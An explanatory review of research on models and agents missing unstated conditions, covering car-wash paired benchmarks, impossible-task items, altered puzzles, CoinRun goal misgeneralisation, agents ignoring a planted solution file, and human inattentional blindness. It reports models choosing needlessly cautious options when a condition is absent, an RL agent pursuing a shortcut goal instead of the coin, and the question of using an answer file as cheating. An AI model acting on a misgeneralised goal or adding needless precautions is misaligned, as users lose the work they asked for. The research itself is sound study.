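A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash can answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. The two explanations predict different answers when someone is going there to buy a gift card. A model that takes into account whether the car is needed should then recommend walking, while one that tends to choose the cautious option would still recommend driving.

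CORE-100, the third test in *The Model Says Walk*, has 100 pairs of questions. The two versions in one pair differ only in whether a person has to move a couch or a lamp. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best option in each version and the best option changed between them. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026.

The scoring uses two proportions. *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often a model chooses the option the condition requires when the condition applies. *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses the same option after the researchers have removed the condition. The difference is the model's selectivity:

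*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

GPT-5.4 chose the required option in 91.6% of cases when the condition applied (*p*<sub>A</sub>) and in 30.6% of cases when it was absent, so its selectivity was *S* = 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. A model that always chose this cautious option would have a *p*<sub>A</sub> of 1 and a selectivity of 0.

| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | *S* | *p*<sub>A</sub>, presence only |
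|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

All ten models applied an absent condition more often than they missed a real one. They applied an absent condition in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with about 10% for the human raters. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the raters' selectivity of 0.867, but this figure is biased in the raters' favor because the same ratings determined which questions were kept.

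Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious option for both versions of the question. It would have ranked first on a test without the second versions, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. A model that makes this error also misses an obvious feature, the fact that makes the precaution unnecessary. *S* weights the two errors equally, although an unnecessary precaution usually does a user less harm than a plan that cannot work.

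The models also still made the original error. Across all ten, *p*<sub>A</sub> was 0.73 for conditions of presence and at least 0.92 for every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Danilevsky says in IBM's article that chatbots now answer the car-wash question correctly because they have learned it. If so, some of them did not apply what they learned to the tyre question.

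Grading can create errors in paired tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions mentioned the condition from the first version of a question, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong. It made no mistakes when the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply. For CORE-100 itself, a simple program read the chosen option from each reply.

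### Impossible tasks full of numbers

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested a harder situation, in which no option works and the model has to point this out. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items. In one, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per load and a charge of 8 yuan per trip. The user asks how many trips this takes and what it costs. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

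A model passes if it recognises the problem early and declines to work out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed fewer than 30%.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept only items that a model had failed. Four strong models took turns attempting each candidate item. If a model answered correctly, another model rewrote the item to hide the trap better. When a model failed, the researchers repeated the test five times to make sure the failure wasn't a fluke. Items selected this way would produce low scores even if such failures were rare. Wu and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses.

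They also found that models passed less often when an item contained more numbers, and took this as evidence that numbers distract models from the condition. But the items may also differ in other ways. Items about tools that lack a necessary property, such as the funnel, were the hardest and also had the most numbers on average. Adding numbers to the same item would be a better test.

A model that fails an item may still have the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues took replies in which a model had identified the problem but worked out the plan anyway, and questioned the same model again. In one version, they removed the task and asked only whether the central claim was realistic, for instance whether an open funnel can hold sand. The four models gave passing answers in 90.1% to 96.5% of these cases.

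The researchers concluded that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That conclusion was almost guaranteed for these replies, because the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. The test left out replies that never mentioned it, where the knowledge might be missing. Every claim was also false, so a model that called everything unrealistic would have passed. The result does show that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate steps. In Wunderlich's test, too, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash, then chose "walk".

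### The same model at the top and near the bottom

DeepSeek V4 Pro came first of ten models on CORE-100 and tenth of twelve on SaliTrap. It is not an isolated case, because the four models that took both tests come out in nearly the opposite order:

| | CORE-100, *S* | CORE-100, *p*<sub>R</sub> | SaliTrap, items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 0.12 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | 0.12 | 23.8% |
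| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.18 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.31 | 41.2% |

The way Wu and colleagues selected their items can't easily explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the others. The four models they used for the selection included Claude Opus 4.7, which got the best score, but not DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The difference in the required response is a more likely explanation. CORE-100 has the model choose between two options, one of which is correct, whereas SaliTrap has the user request a calculation that the model must refuse. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the problem but did the calculation anyway in another 33.2% of the items, compared with 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. If identifying the problem were enough to pass, the gap between the two models' scores would shrink from about 40 percentage points to about 21. Much of DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score therefore comes from doing what the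 user asks even after identifying the problem.

SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, which may also matter, because a tendency to find obstacles can only raise a model's score. On CORE-100, the same tendency lowers the score when the condition is absent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 applied absent conditions more often than the two DeepSeek models, and they also did better on SaliTrap. With only four models, this could be a coincidence. Adding feasible tasks to SaliTrap would show whether it is. The tests also differ in language, since Wu and colleagues wrote SaliTrap in Chinese and CORE-100 is in English.

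Both scores depend on other habits as well as on how well a model notices unstated conditions, so neither ranking is a general measure of that ability. A developer who looked at only one score could draw the wrong conclusion about which model to trust.

### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. One original puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the text gives equal numbers of purple and yellow. If each purple chameleon meets a yellow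 one, they all become maroon.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, GPT-4o's from 75.3% to 19.6% and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. The replies often contained pieces of the original solution. Depending on the model, for 14 to 40 of the 97 easy puzzles the reply was wrong and almost identical to the solution of the famous version. o1 gave the right answer about the chameleons but used the mathematics of the original puzzle and never mentioned the simple pairing.

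To check whether the models could solve the easy puzzles at all, the researchers retold 64 of them with a different setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. The table shows the percentage of these 64 that some of the models got right:

| | Famous version | Easy version | Easy version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
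| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

The logic was the same in the last two columns, so the familiar wording must have caused at least some of the errors. For o3, the difference is about three puzzles, too few to say much about that model alone.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models got 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while 100 people got 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick.

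Memorization seems to be one cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text. The more closely a model's continuation matched the riddle, the more likely the model was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But memorization doesn't always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Claude solved 34.6% of the altered riddles and Gemini solved 86.0%.

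The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had often memorised the riddles. People who know the original might give its answer to an altered version if they read quickly. The models also answered without extended reasoning.

Malek and colleagues found that models that reason before answering generally did better on the easy puzzles, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case in which a reasoning model did worse. The puzzle was a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem in which the pair was permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning answered that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model considered this reading but rejected it as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and arrived at the Fibonacci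 sequence. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests for the same kind of error with 25 puzzles whose numbers or rules the researchers changed by hand.

Newer models are good at ordinary puzzles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 139 of 193 puzzles written by people, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 127 of those 139. The set included 75 riddles, and at least one of the models tested solved 72 of them. Older models had also done well on unaltered puzzles like these, so the scores don't show whether the newer models would notice a changed word.

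### Prompts that seem to help

Since models often have the knowledge they need, a better prompt might get them to use it. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car-wash question. When told that it was an expert adviser, the model still failed all 20 trials. Jo then also told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, and it correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and as getting the person there in the other three.

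The order in which a model gives its answer and its reasoning appears to matter. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the same instructions. When Jo put them inside a commercial interview coach's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also told the model to begin with specifics. In one reply, the model recommended walking in the first line, then worked through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

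Wu and colleagues also reported large gains from instructing models to check first whether the task was physically possible. The pass rate on SaliTrap rose from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1. However, neither they nor Jo tested the prompts on similar questions without the hidden condition. A prompt that made a model answer "drive" or object more often would look successful in both studies even if the model were no better at detecting the condition.

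On the pairs in CORE-100, the gains almost disappeared. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.041.

Prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised *p*<sub>A</sub> by only 0.004 and *p*<sub>R</sub> by 0.049, which left the model less selective than before. The prompt should have helped more, because nearly all of the model's errors on questions where a condition applied involved presence. On HOB the same prompt had seemed to help, raising the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly ten times out of ten from 65.8% to 74.8%.

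A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity much more, from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model still chose the required option when the condition applied, but it also chose that option far more often than before when the condition was absent.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) also found with probes that two open models encode the condition, but they report much greater harm from ordinary prompts. Across ten models, their four prompts raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.04 on average when the condition applied, but widened the gap between accuracy with and without the condition by 0.44 to 0.47. The two studies have overlapping teams and similar questions, so differences this large probably come from the methods. Grading is one possibility, given how badly GPT-5.4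 graded answers when its instructions mentioned an absent condition.

The format of CORE-100 may have hidden some benefits of Jo's instructions. Models had to state their choice on the first line, so a model that did not reason beforehand could not write down the conditions first. In Jo's follow-up, the same framework failed when the answer came before the reasoning. Only DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, clearly improved on CORE-100. Repeating the test on the same pairs, but letting every model write out its reasoning before choosing, would show whether Jo's instructions make models respond to the condition or only make them more cautious.

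## Agents that pass over what is in front of them

Most of the language models in the previous tests had one chance to take an unstated condition into account. An agent has more chances because it receives the result of each action before choosing the next, often for dozens of steps. Agents still pass over things that would let them complete their task, such as a coin in the middle of the screen or a file containing the answer.

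### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to a reward become more likely. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

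The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The coin is the core feature, and the right-hand end of the level is a shortcut that predicted the reward perfectly during training.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and counted how often the agent got the coin. It succeeded in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right succeeded in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

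Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent's network, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the agent ran through all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall. Neither result shows whether the network encoded the coin without using it.

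### How many varied levels it takes

Langosco and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Other tasks need more exceptions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in small grid mazes. In one task, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the agent did not learn to go for the cheese unless it was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10%, while a task in which the cheese was usually on a dish needed about 1%.

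A simple argument explains how a shortcut can survive a few exceptions. Let α be the share of training levels in which the shortcut fails, and let the reward in each level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the shortcut then falls short of the best possible average by at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average, the shortcut can survive whenever

α ≤ ε

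The argument shows that the shortcut can survive, but other influences decide whether it does.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Levels in which the shortcut fails have high regret, so they come up more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, this worked when the shortcut failed in only 1% of the available levels. However, the method needs to know the best achievable reward, and one version that estimated it from the agent's past results did worse than standard training on the keys-and-chests task.

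The cue an agent follows also depends on what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different goals. They then tested which of two objects each agent went for. When the second goal had the same colour as the first but a new shape, the agents learned to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young connect this to gradient starvation, in which one feature deprives another of its learning signal.

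Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. In a later maze experiment, agents generally followed shape more than colour. The two experiments used different objects and training, so they don't show that agents always favour one feature over the other.

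### A solution left in the working folder

The agents in these games learned a single kind of task from scratch. Many current agents are instead language models, and a program called a scaffold connects them to a computer. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the output becomes part of the model's input for the next step.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested what AI agents do when the complete solution to their task is available in their environment. They used three existing benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, which has varied command-line jobs; SWE-Bench Verified, which has real problems in software projects; and AppWorld, which has everyday tasks such as managing emails and calendars through simulated apps. In the first two, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command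 called "solution" to the list that appears when the agent asks for help, with a description saying that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

The study measures two rates. Discovery is the share of attempts in which a command's output revealed the solution to the model. Interaction is the share in which the agent then did something with it, such as opening the file or calling the command. Discovery means only that the text reached the model's input, so it doesn't establish that the model registered what the text meant. Dividing one rate by the other gives the share of discovered solutions that agents used:

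share used = interaction / discovery

The table gives all three as percentages. The version of Command A here is one that the researchers had trained on tasks resembling Terminal-Bench.

| | Discovery | Interaction | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| Terminal-Bench, Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
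| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench, Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AppWorld, Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

AppWorld gives the most extreme result. gpt-oss-120b received documentation for a command that provides the solution in 97.54% of attempts, but called the command in only 0.53%. It completed 43.1% of the tasks, barely more than the 40.5% it completed without a solution available. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution far more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

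Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, even under the best settings. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, but on Terminal-Bench the other two models used about 63% of the solutions they found. Whether gpt-oss-120b used a solution also varied between attempts at the same task. Over ten attempts per task, it used the solution at least once on 82.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

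The instructions may explain part of the gap between benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench instructions required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task, while the AppWorld instructions only required it to find out which commands were available. The models were also not the strongest of 2026, so newer agents might do better.

### What changed the rate

Giving agents more tools made them interact with the solution less. On SWE-Bench, the researchers compared a plain command line with a command line plus a file editor in two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Terminus. Adding the editor cut gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent and from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus. For a version of Command A trained on software repairs, the rate fell from 11.1% to 5.4% in SWE-agent but only from 21.5% to 19.0% in Terminus. The paper's summary that removing the editor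 roughly doubles interaction therefore fits only the SWE-agent results.

The editor also helped agents solve the original tasks. In SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of them with the editor and 5.8% without it. This contradicts the paper's general claim that agents do best on ordinary tasks under the same settings that make them use solutions most. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing out of habit instead of looking around first, but they didn't test this.

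More reasoning had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 17.65% of the solutions it discovered at its low reasoning setting, 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. Its interaction rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench, but stayed close to zero at every setting on AppWorld.

Changing the prompt also raised gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate on Terminal-Bench. The rate was 23.1% with a basic prompt, 29.3% with an instruction to explore first, and 37.1% with an instruction to investigate every file. The researchers used the last prompt for their main Terminal-Bench results, so in more than half of the attempts in which gpt-oss-120b discovered the solution, it failed to open a file that its instructions told it to open. The instruction to investigate every file may not explain the whole improvement, because another prompt in the paper combined it with a request to reflect after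 each step and reached only 30.6%.

The researchers got better results than with any of these methods by inserting a message when the solution first appeared. The message asked whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant to the task, and it raised the interaction rate to 53.3%. Telling the agent to find and run the file raised the rate to 95.0%, and the agent completed 81.7% of the tasks. As with the impossible tasks in SaliTrap, the model could often use what it had passed over once the prompt drew attention to it.

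The evidence on fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of tasks) is less clear. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on the broader range of tasks resembling Terminal-Bench. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version completed more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but had a lower interaction rate (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Its interaction rate was also lower on Terminal-Bench (40.8% compared with 50.3%). There, however, it discovered fewer solutions, and both versions used about 63% of those they discovered.

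Training on one kind of task can also have the opposite effect. The version trained on software repairs had an interaction rate of 21.5% on SWE-Bench, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on tasks resembling Terminal-Bench. The training method may also have mattered, because the researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt at each training task, which could teach an agent not to look around. They also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents use unexpected information, and none raised the interaction rate.

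### Overlooking the solution or declining it

An agent might notice the solution and leave it alone because using it looks like cheating, or because the file looks like a trap. Engländer and colleagues tested this by having GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three steps after each discovery, in attempts where they never used the solution. It sorted the attempts into five categories:

| gpt-oss-120b, % of unused discoveries | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
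|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the solution | 50.0 | 96.8 | 78.3 |
| Mentioned it without investigating | 44.6 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| Suspected a trap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Planned to use it but didn't | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

There were also no cases of a suspected trap in GLM-4.7's own attempts. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand, and the quoted evidence was correct each time.

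These results are strong evidence against the trap explanation, at least as a reason that agents state. They are weaker evidence about cheating, which had no category of its own. A refusal to cheat would probably count as preferring one's own approach, which was rare. But GLM-4.7 might have put a brief remark about cheating under "mentioned it without investigating", which covers almost half of the Terminal-Bench cases.

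An agent can mention something in its input without following it up, as one published AppWorld attempt shows. The agent had to message roommates and friends who had no Venmo account. In its reasoning, it listed the eleven available apps, with "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and then turned to the phone app. The next two steps also dealt only with the phone app. Nothing in them suggests that the agent was suspicious of "solution" or avoided it because using it would be cheating, but a single attempt can't show how typical this is.

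Changing the file's name provides better evidence on whether the agent avoided files that looked like answer keys. If it had, it should have opened the file more often under a neutral name. But on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b had almost the same interaction rate when the file was called "README.md" (37.5%) as when it was called "solution.sh" (37.1%). On SWE-Bench, the rate was 7.0% for "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" and 8.4% for "SOLUTION.sh". The word "solution" seems to have neither attracted nor deterred the agent much, although two opposite effects could have cancelled out. AppWorld, where agents used the solution least, had no such test.

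The instructions on all three benchmarks also told agents to complete the task "all by yourself". The rest of that sentence is about not asking the user for help, but an agent could take the phrase as a reason to leave a ready-made answer alone. The 95.0% rate under a direct order can't rule this out, because the order also gave permission. The question about relevance is more informative because it raised the rate without giving permission.

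A model's written reasoning may not record everything that influences it, so agents may have learned to leave answers alone without saying so. This could be tested by telling agents that they may use anything they find, without pointing them to the solution. On present evidence, the agents seem to have overlooked the solution in most of the failures, particularly on SWE-Bench, where they almost never mentioned the file.

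Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity". Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue for a stricter use of the word, in which a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions in order to improve them, and retains what it has learned. This definition concerns how a system works, so opening a solution file would not make an agent curious. The interaction rate measures only how often information in the model's input changes what the agent does next.

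### The gorilla in the scatter plot

People can also miss the most striking thing in a dataset when they have a specific task. For *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) made up the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people so that plotting one against the other drew a waving gorilla. They adapted the idea from a well-known video in which viewers counting basketball passes can overlook someone in a gorilla suit. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in average step count. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high in the second group (*P* = 0.034), though the comparison included just 33 students.

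Many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, so they could not have noticed the gorilla in the plot. Yanai and Lercher replied to critics in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that the gorilla was simply a way to tell whether students had made the plot.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) describes repeating the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models drew the scatter plot and then reported averages and correlations without mentioning the gorilla. The programs they used may have shown the plot to the user but not to the models. But the models also failed to name the gorilla when they were given the plot as an image. GPT-4o described an "artistic pattern", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted curves and bands that made the data look artificial.

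This trial used one conversation with each model and only the open-ended instructions, so it can't show whether specific hypotheses would have made the models do worse. Earlier messages may have affected the results. In an online discussion, *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?*, a reader reported that GPT-4o saw the gorilla when given the plot at the start of a new conversation, and suspected that the previous messages had kept it focused on summary statistics. In another informal trial, *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, OpenAI's data analysis tool drew the gorilla and then reported a statistical test.

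*Does visualization help AI understand data?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described datasets more accurately when they also received a correct plot. They had more trouble when a plot contradicted what they expected. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) found that models could describe the relationship they expected between two variables instead of the one in the plot.

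This weakness has shrunk. Posit (2026), a company that makes data analysis software, reports that scores on its test of such plots jumped in spring 2026. Before that, neither giving Claude Opus 4.5 more time to reason nor having a separate copy of a model describe the plot first had worked.

Posit's newer test uses subtler faults, such as a few points lying exactly on a straight line because someone filled in missing values. The agent analyses data, draws a plot containing the fault, and gets full marks if it mentions the fault unprompted. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit expects only an attentive analyst to do well, so these faults are not obvious features. Models usually reported more conspicuous faults, so Posit attributes the low scores to limited vision rather than a failure to report faults they see.

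Agents sometimes added an unrequested fitted trend line, and they then seemed much less likely to notice the fault. The line might hide the fault or draw the model's attention to the overall trend. Posit did not assign the lines at random, so the plots where agents drew them may also have been the harder ones.

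## How people and animals miss obvious things

People overlook things in plain view when they are busy with something else. Animals can learn almost nothing about a clear signal if they can already predict what will follow it. These effects have different causes, and the second is closer to how a network learns to rely on a shortcut.

### Counting passes

The gorilla in Yanai and Lercher's scatter plot refers to an experiment in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999). Viewers watched a 75-second video in which three players in white shirts passed a basketball among themselves while three in black passed another. After about 45 seconds, a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. In other versions, a woman with an open umbrella walked through instead. Viewers counted one team's passes, wrote down their count and then answered four increasingly direct questions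 about whether they had noticed anything else.

Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed the gorilla or the woman, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The figure was 58% when the researchers layered separately filmed players over each other, making everyone partly transparent, but 33% of viewers still missed the event in ordinary footage. In another version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and only six of 12 viewers noticed it.

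What people noticed depended on what they were counting. Across the gorilla versions, 58% of viewers who watched the black team noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those who watched the white team. Simons and Chabris could not tell whether the gorilla was easier to notice when it resembled the players people watched or harder to notice when it resembled the ones they ignored. Having a task clearly affects what people notice. In an earlier version by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, only six of 28 people who tracked the passes reported the woman with the umbrella, while people who simply watched always noticed her.

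Experts can miss things in their own field. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set also contained a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. A gorilla has no medical meaning, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, also covers studies that used objects a radiologist ought to report, such as a large breast mass.

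### Registering more than one reports

People who say they didn't notice an object may still have registered some of its features. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this online with more than 25,000 people. In their first experiment, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at the same time, to the left or right. Afterwards, 28.6% of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of them chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people who had missed a red or blue line also named its colour correctly more often than expected by chance.

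These are group results, so they don't show what any one person registered. If 27% of the people who denied noticing the line knew its side and the rest guessed, the group would score about 64%. It could get the same score if everyone had a faint impression of the line. Some people may have said "no" because they were unsure, but that can't fully explain the result, since the 204 people who were most confident that they had noticed nothing also beat chance.

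The evidence that some information remains is strong, but the amount can be tiny. The effect was much smaller in the final experiment, which used a display more like the gorilla video. An orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the walls. Nartker and colleagues measured sensitivity by *d*′, which is 0 at chance level. For people who had missed the shape, it was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape. If they favoured neither answer, these scores correspond to about 52% and 55% correct. They did no better than chance at naming the side.

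It is also unclear whether this information is conscious. In The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, Simons says the study shows that awareness is not all-or-nothing. But people can guess correctly without awareness, and Simons and Chabris had already noted that an object people don't consciously perceive can influence their later decisions. People may also see the object and immediately forget it. In an older experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, stopping the video just after the woman with the umbrella had left did not help viewers report her, so any forgetting would have to be almost immediate.

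In the car-wash tests, the need to bring the car lowered the language models' preference for walking, often without changing their answer. Similarly, a weak impression of a red line could be enough to improve a person's guess but not enough for them to say "yes, I noticed something". The two cases are alike only in the gap between what a system registers and what it answers, and the causes may differ.

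### Blocking and overshadowing

Viewers who missed the gorilla in the video did so because of what they were doing at the time, whereas a classifier that ignores a cow does so because of what it learned from thousands of earlier examples. The classifier is more like an animal learning which signals matter.

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, worked with rats that pressed a bar for food. A noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so Kamin measured learning with a ratio:

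ratio = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

Here *B* is the number of presses during the signal and *A* the number in the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing completely. Three groups then received the light alone:

| Training, always followed by shock | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 times | 0.05 |
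| Noise 16 times, then noise and light together 8 times | 0.45 |
| Noise 24 times, never the light | 0.44 |

The first two groups had received the light and the shock together equally often. Yet the rats that had already learned that the noise predicted the shock responded to the light much like rats that had never had it paired with a shock. This effect is called blocking.

Kamin first suspected that the noise held the rats' attention so firmly that they did not notice the light, but his own data ruled out the simplest form of this idea. When the light was first added to the noise, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so they must have noticed the light. Rats could also use the light when it carried new information. After a single trial of noise and light without a shock, one group's ratio for the pair was 0.31, while rats that had received the noise alone without a shock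 stayed at 0.02.

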